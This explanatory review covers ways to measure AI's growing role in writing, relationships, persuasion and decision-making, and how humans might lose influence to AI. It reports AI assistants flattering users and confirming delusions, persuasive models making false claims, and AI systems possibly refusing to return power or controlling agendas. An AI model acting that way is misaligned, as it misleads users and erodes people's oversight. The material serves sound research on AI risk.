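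*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) ran the commercial version of Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. If larger papers accounted for half of all reading, these articles would make up about 5.5% of reading, less than their share of articles published.

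False alarms are unlikely to explain the 9.1%, because an independent test found that Pangram flagged only 0.08% of human texts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but they also compared it with a rival detector, GPTZero. In a sample of articles, GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of those Pangram had labelled human and 78% of those it had labelled as involving AI. Readers would rarely have known about the AI, since only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined by hand disclosed it.

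### Shifts in vocabulary

The second approach tracks word frequencies across thousands of documents instead of classifying each one. AI models use some words, such as "delve", more often than people do, so a sudden rise in those words is evidence of AI writing. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied this approach to 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025.

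They began with 379 words whose use had risen markedly since ChatGPT. For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would have used it without AI. For example, the trend predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise not have contained the word. AI must therefore have influenced at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts. In general, if *q* is the observed share of documents with the word and *p* the predicted share:

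AI-assisted share ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

This is a minimum because AI can edit an abstract without adding "these". To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, since AI is much less likely to avoid all of them. For whole papers, the estimate reached 89% in December 2025. Choosing the set that gives the highest result could bias the estimate upwards, but in tests on simulated data, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true share.

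The 89% is the share of papers with any sign of AI assistance, so a paper in which AI polished one paragraph counts as much as one it drafted entirely. In samples of equal length, the researchers found AI's vocabulary in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but people may be picking up words from AI and using them unaided, or avoiding words that readers now associate with it.

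Researchers can also use vocabulary to estimate AI's share of a set of texts by having AI write samples and calculating what mixture of those and human texts would produce the observed word frequencies. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes this method as more stable and accurate than classifying documents one by one. But the result depends on which model writes the samples and how researchers prompt it. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35% and 18%.

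Weixin Liang and colleagues applied the mixture method to corporate and official writing. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. These figures are probably too low for 2026.

*the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026) tracked unspaced em dashes instead of words in press releases from members of the US Congress. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025, after four stable years. If AI caused the whole rise, the formula above implies that at least about 14% of releases involved AI. A popular new writing template could have had the same effect, and the study describes its result as exploratory.

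### Whether the text expresses its author's view

None of these methods shows whose ideas a text contains. In the 2025 biomedical papers, AI's estimated share was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for other countries. Many authors in the second group presumably had their own findings and wanted help with the language. Without AI, some might have paid a translator or published nothing in English, so AI may have increased their influence.

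*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a study of over 40,000 news articles in which AI text was concentrated in introductions, not conclusions. This may mean that journalists write the main judgements themselves, though an introduction also frames the rest of the article.

AI can also change what an author thinks. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants who used an assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Someone who accepts such suggestions may sincerely say that the text expresses her view, because her view has changed. To detect this, researchers would have to record authors' opinions before they write, then ask readers who don't know those opinions what position the finished text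 takes.

A culture can also lose variety when every author agrees with what she publishes. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. This effect would show up in a measure of similarity between works but not in AI's share of text.

### Relationships with AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues name companionship among the functions that AI could take over and propose tracking how common and how deep relationships with AI are. Estimates of prevalence depend heavily on whether they count people or conversations. Common Sense Media, a US charity, surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. In the same year, Anthropic found that companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude.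 Neither figure measures how much of anyone's social life involves AI. The first includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, and the second comes from a product that people mainly use for other things.

Hours of use would measure depth better, but they don't show whether AI replaces other company. A widower who talks to a chatbot at night may have had nobody else to talk to, while a student who does the same may have stopped calling her friends. Researchers would have to survey the same people over time about whom they turn to first with a problem and how often they see friends. The survey would also need to cover friends who use AI to write their messages to each other.

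In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

Users' reactions to product changes offer another way to measure dependence. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The complaints came from the most attached users, so they don't show how common such attachment is. But the episode shows that a company can end or alter many relationships at once, and that users could still get it to reverse a decision.

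### Persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, having them talk to an AI, and asking again. A control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its arguments with facts, increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. The more persuasive versions tended to make more false claims.

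Persuasion doesn't always reduce people's influence over their own lives. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If those people now understand the world better, they may be more able to pursue what they want. A useful test would therefore record how far people's opinions moved, whether the AI's claims were true, and whether people knew they were talking to an AI.

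The people in these experiments had agreed to listen, but an AI's effect on a society also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot conversation moves a voter's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1% of voters have one. The average opinion shifts by 0.1 points. A recommendation system that moves opinions by only half a point but reaches 80% of voters shifts the average by 0.4 points. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive chatbots, the average may not move, even if AI wrote most of the arguments that voters heard.

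## Measures of human influence

A measure of AI use gives little information about human influence unless it also shows what people could have done differently. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to adoption metrics, which can give the same result for people who have gained control and people who have lost it. For example, a survey of AI use would record the same figure for two architects who each have AI draw 90% of their plans. One might check every drawing against the design she has in mind and send back any that differ, while the other asks for a nice house and submits the first result.

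The forum post suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she imagined has more influence over it than one who types a prompt and keeps the best result, which is closer to curating. Researchers could test how well the architects predict the AI's output by having them sketch each house before the AI draws it, then comparing the two drawings. Prediction is only part of influence, however, because people can also predict things they have no power to change.

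Adoption metrics can still set an upper limit on delegation. If AI plays a part in only 5% of a court's judgments, it can't have settled more than 5% of them. The limit becomes less useful as adoption approaches 100%, which is when measuring human influence matters most.

### When handing over decisions could increase control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A well-aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what people want, could handle complex problems better than they do and so increase their effective control. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake.

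People often keep control over decisions they delegate to other people. Someone who hires a good lawyer will probably get more of what she wants from a court than if she spoke for herself. She keeps control as long as she can dismiss the lawyer and he follows her instructions when she changes her mind, for example by settling a case she had wanted to fight. A measure of AI's role could test the same two conditions. Researchers could change the goal people give a system, see whether the results change accordingly, and check whether people can replace the system.

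*Human empowerment in an AI society* defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence by "humans, or human-endorsed values". An AI that kept pursuing the values people held in 2026 would preserve the influence of those values. But if people later changed their minds and the AI didn't respond, the people would have lost their influence, even though statistics on income, health and satisfaction might show no loss.

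It also matters whose control increases. The notes argue that people would still own capital if their labour became worthless, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned, but they concede that economic power would probably become highly concentrated. They guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If that guess is right, human influence is still worth measuring, but by person or group, because an average for humanity could stay the same while a few dozen people gained what everyone else lost.

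The handover argument also assumes that people can tell whether an AI is well aligned. The notes themselves describe how competition could make people unable to tell. In their scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who like being flattered and want an advantage over other people. Sellers then invest less in making their products truthful, and most people use AI systems that play down the risks.

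A final argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is a good reason not to treat every delegation as an emergency. But people would have to notice the problem while they still had the skills and authority to act, so the argument makes measurement more important.

### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring influence by identifying which groups can settle a decision. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. The model measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to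 them.

On a five-seat company board that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a matter, so each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal decisive coalition. The table shows the makeup of these groups as AI systems take over seats.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | AI-only coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
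| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

AI's share of the seats rises by 20 percentage points with each AI seat, but people's ability to act without AI falls much faster at first. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, people can still win any vote, but only if all three agree. With three, people can no longer form a majority on their own, and the AI systems can decide any matter by themselves.

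Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose influence. The table illustrates one, which they call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide. In another, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the company abolished two seats and left the remaining three to people, any two members could settle a matter. Every coalition would still be all-human, but the minimal size would fall from three to two. In the table, the minimal size stays at three even as AI systems join the coalitions, so a measure of human influence needs to include both size and composition.

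Counting seats can understate AI's influence if the AI systems vote alike, which is likely if they run on the same model. Suppose a five-member board has two AI systems that always vote together and three people who each vote at random. The AI systems lose only if all three people vote against them, which happens one time in eight, so with 40% of the seats they are on the winning side 87.5% of the time. If all five members were people voting at random, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time.

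Few boards give AI a formal vote, but their members can still ask it for advice. If three of five human members ask the same model how to vote and always follow its answers, those answers determine the outcome of every vote. In an interview on RAND's website, Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before he consults a model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A board could similarly have members record a provisional vote before they see any AI advice. The share of votes that then change would indicate how much the advice matters, though some changes would be improvements.

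### Choosing what people vote on

The third way to lose influence in the model is agenda control. An AI system that chooses the options can greatly influence a vote without having a seat or giving advice. Suppose five people with the following preferences have to decide the future of a factory.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Modernise | Relocate | Sell |
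| Two | Relocate | Sell | Modernise |
| One | Sell | Modernise | Relocate |

When five people vote between two options at a time, modernising beats relocating by 3 to 2, relocating beats selling by 4 to 1, and selling beats modernising by 3 to 2. An AI system that picks the two options for the final vote can therefore make any of the three options win. The five people still vote freely and a real majority wins, so a count of the seats held by people shows no loss of human influence.

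The system wouldn't need to intend any of this. If it left out the option with the lowest projected profit, its profit forecast would determine the factory's future. AI is less able to influence the result when one option would beat each of the others, but it can still prevent that option from winning by leaving it out.

Analysts could include agenda control in the coalition count by treating the AI as a member that must approve any winning option. Each minimal coalition on this board would then consist of three people and the AI, leaving no all-human coalition. This would overstate the AI's power if members could easily add their own options. A company could record how often members add options and how often those options win. For a sample of decisions, it could also show the board the options the AI left out and ask whether any would have changed the vote.

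### The end state and the way back

In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, meaning that this group can settle any choice and nobody can settle one without the agreement of all its members. Most societies are far from this. A jury, for example, can convict a defendant but can't set taxes or elect a company's directors. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes a similar structure in social choice theory, in which the only winning coalitions are one group and every larger group that contains it. If that group has only one member, that member is a dictator.

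A group can have a single minimal coalition even when its members have lost no influence. If a board of five people can act only unanimously, its only minimal coalition is the whole board, and each member has a veto. Analysts therefore need to know who belongs to the coalition and who is left out. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel human dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. If AI replaced the dictator, the decisive coalition would change from entirely human to entirely AI, but most people would have no less influence than before.

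Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. AI systems would be in control and might not give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

People can lose the ability to reverse a delegation before they lose the ability to decide. Suppose the five-seat board needs four votes to change its own rules. If AI systems hold two seats, the three people can still win every ordinary vote when they agree, but they need at least one AI system's vote to abolish the AI seats. A measure that covered only ordinary decisions would show that people were still in charge.

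Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. A tax office could test this each year by having staff process a sample of returns without AI. Suppose the office once needed 50 officials to handle all its returns, and only 20 people now have the skills. Without AI, it could process about 40% of the returns and would need to train 30 more people to handle the rest. The office could estimate how long a full reversal would take by adding the time needed to train them, regain access to files and change the rules.

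This estimate might grow from months to years even if software settled the same 60% of returns every year, because the officials who know how to assess those returns would gradually retire.

Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would have to specify whether people need the power to act or only the power to block. If AI holds three seats on a six-seat board that needs four votes to act, the people on the board can block any proposal but can't pass one alone. That might be enough to prevent an air strike, but not to end a harmful policy that continues until the board votes to stop it.

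Boudreaux lists simpler warning signs that organisations could track: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system has authority over one task or many. His team is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. An audit would have to cover how an organisation uses the model as well as the model itself, since the same model could draft minutes for one board and choose the options for another.

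### How many options people have

Other formal measures ask what a person could bring about, whether or not she ever does it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced one of them, called empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much difference an agent's actions can make to what happens next:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here *A* is the action, *S′* is the state that follows, and *I* is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. With eight actions, empowerment is 3 bits if each reliably leads to a different state, because 2³ is 8, and zero if they all lead to the same state. A benefit claimant who can appeal by phone, by letter, online or in person therefore has zero empowerment if every appeal gets the same automatic refusal.

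Empowerment counts distinguishable results, whether or not anyone would want them. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which takes account of goals. They imagine giving an agent many different goals at random and ask how well it could achieve each of them from its current position, on average:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

For each goal, R(*s*) is the reward the agent gets in its current state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward it could collect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward in a single period.

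For example, imagine a worker who can choose one employer and must stay there for good. If the value of each job to her is an independent random number between 0 and 1, her POWER with *n* employers to choose from is *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine employers it is 0.9, with three it is 0.75, and with one it is 0.5. Losing six of the nine options lowers her POWER by 0.15, and losing two of the remaining three lowers it by another 0.25. Each of the later losses matters more, which a simple count of options wouldn't show. However, the calculation assumes that the jobs differ, and nine employers that use the same hiring software and offer the same terms amount to one option.

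Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study why AI systems with many different goals might all tend to keep their options open, which in some settings means gaining power. When applied to people, both empowerment and POWER can give a high score to someone who doesn't know what her options do, like the owner of the unlabelled remote control in the forum post. Suppose the remote has four buttons, each with a different result, and she wants one particular result. Her empowerment is 2 bits whether or not the buttons are labelled. POWER assumes that she chooses optimally, as if she knew which button to press. If she has to guess and her first press is final, she has only a 25% chance of getting the result she wants.

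If she can undo each press, though, she will find the right button in at most four tries. Being able to reverse a decision therefore helps people learn what their options do, as well as recover from mistakes. The same may apply to institutions. A city that can try an AI system in one district and withdraw it can learn more about its options than a city that has to sign a 20-year contract.

A reader of the forum post compares the piano with software that lets a composer specify sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound a piano can, and many more, but most composers could do more with the piano. The design of the controls can therefore matter more than the number of possible results. The post warns against making an AI system maximise formal empowerment, because it could offer people more and more options they didn't understand.

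To measure usable influence, researchers could give people a goal and see how many achieve it. Suppose an AI service allows customers to correct a false record about themselves, and 12 of 100 volunteers succeed within an hour, compared with 95 of 100 experts. Most people then can't use an option that everyone formally has. Such tests are practical for a single service. It is hard to see how researchers could calculate either formal measure for a whole society, because nobody can list every state a national economy could reach, and one person's options often depend on what other people choose.

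### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Even people with good options can lose influence if an AI system misleads them or chooses for them. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

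The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above conservation, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

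A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. The study therefore mainly measures the potential for distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The table summarises the moderate and severe levels.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
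| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different parts of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. It kept about 110,000, or 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on the full scale.

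Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers are in the sample, and their move to Claude Code could by itself raise the rate on Claude.ai.

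When beliefs were at risk, Claude had usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and had rarely invented something outright. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and users built on each confirmation. When actions were at risk, Claude had most often written a complete script, such as a message to a romantic partner, which the user appeared to send unchanged. Users usually asked for this help and seldom objected to it.

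The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential for distortion had led to actual distortion. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude, and people who still hold a false belief see no reason to regret acting on it.

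### How reliable the ratings are

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for factors that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure overstates the agreement, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The exact matches are a better guide, though they depend on one person's judgement.

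This check is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If Claude wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to 1% of the 110,000 conversations that passed the first filter, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole total. A check of 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. The first filter also misses cases. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. The researchers say that their results don't provide high-precision estimates.

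To confirm the rate of severe cases, people could check a random sample of the conversations that Claude rated severe and a larger sample of those it didn't. Privacy makes this difficult with ordinary conversations. For validation, the researchers used feedback that users had chosen to send to Anthropic, and they saw the main sample only through automated ratings and summaries.

### The trend and user approval

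Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using about 560,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion increased over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. A shift in subject matter cannot explain all of it either, because the rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

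Better models could also raise the measured rate, because users would have fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them to complain about basic errors, and 20 of the 1,000 have potential for distortion, a rate of 2%. If a new model eliminates half of the complaints and nothing else changes, users rate 800 conversations and the rate rises to 2.5%.

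Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those with signs that they had adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when there were signs of distorted actions, often including regret. The forum post lists people's own reports among the possible signs of disempowerment, but this finding suggests that people can be disempowered without reporting it, at least until something goes wrong. The finding doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

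High approval could still be harmful if companies train their models on it. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which guides training by scoring answers on how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers by these scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This kind of training might therefore not make the problem much worse, but it probably wouldn't solve it either.

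### From a conversation to a society

A distorted conversation can seriously harm one person without changing how much influence people have over society. If Claude confirms 76,000 different false beliefs in a day, most of their effects on an election may cancel out, but giving 76,000 voters the same false belief about a candidate could change the result. The rate of distortion would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to measure how similar the errors are and whether they affect the same decision.

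Society can also become less responsive to people whose conversations with AI contain no distortion. A citizen may understand a proposed law, know what she values and write her own objection to it. If an automated system discards the objection before any official sees it, her objection has no influence on the law, even though her conversations with AI would all score "none". The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

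The study also deliberately leaves out some losses that matter to institutions. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, form her own judgements or act on them. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered by this definition. That is sensible for an individual, but the same loss could leave a navy's ships unable to operate when GPS fails, and a reversibility test would count it.

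Researchers could link individual and collective influence more closely by following the same people across many conversations and then into the decisions they take part in. For example, they could recruit members of local councils, record their views on a planning dispute before they consult AI, and compare those views with their eventual votes. The study would also need a group that didn't use AI, because council members change their minds for other reasons.

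### One index or several

Each of these measures covers only part of human influence, so one option is to combine them. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite index of power in the AI industry and among the groups it affects. They argue that a single index can attract public attention and help hold powerful organisations to account, much as the Human Development Index drew attention to aspects of development besides income. Their paper sets out a framework but doesn't calculate any scores. They recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses.

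The index would compare groups of people and organisations, such as technology companies, academics and civil society. This makes it useful for tracking the concentration of power, which is the more likely danger according to the notes on gradual disempowerment. But it wouldn't necessarily show whether people were losing influence to AI. The disparity between groups could increase if one AI company bought its main competitor, even though people still made every decision. It also might not change if every group handed over decisions to AI at the same pace.

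Kim and colleagues also limit the index to power that one actor exercises over another, so it leaves out capacities that people have but aren't using. One example is the ability to take back authority they have delegated. A society might not discover that it had lost this ability until it tried to use it.

Their review of theories of power helps determine what a broader set of indicators should cover. In 1957, Robert Dahl defined power as getting someone to do what she would not otherwise do. Critics added the power to keep issues off the agenda and the power to shape what people want. Seat counts barely measure the last two. If the indicators also tested which options reach people and how AI changes their beliefs and values, they would be harder to satisfy with a purely formal human role.

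Combining such indicators into one score can hide the most important result. Suppose researchers score human influence from 0 to 100 in five areas (work, government, courts, culture and defence), and every area starts at 70. Ten years later, four areas have risen to 80 and defence has fallen to 30. The average is still 70. The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses because it penalises uneven results, falls only to 66. An official who saw only one of these two figures would have little reason to look for the fall in defence.

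No choice of weights can fix this, because influence in one area doesn't necessarily make up for losing it in another. People who have lost control of the armed forces may not keep their influence over the courts for long. Any weights would also be as arbitrary as those in a weighted decision share.

A dashboard shows indicators separately, so it doesn't have to weight them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, aims to do this for economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news. However, readers may pay attention only to the indicators that support what they already think. The site is also described as tracking AI's influence. To show whether people were losing influence, it would need measures of human influence as well, such as how long an organisation would take to return decisions to humans.

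Governments or researchers could combine the advantages of both by publishing every score and setting a minimum for each area in advance. With a minimum of 50, the defence score in the example would trigger an investigation, whatever happened in other areas. The more indicators there are, the more often one of them will fall below its minimum by chance. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeating the measurement before raising an alarm would reduce this to about 5% if the errors in the two measurements were unrelated.
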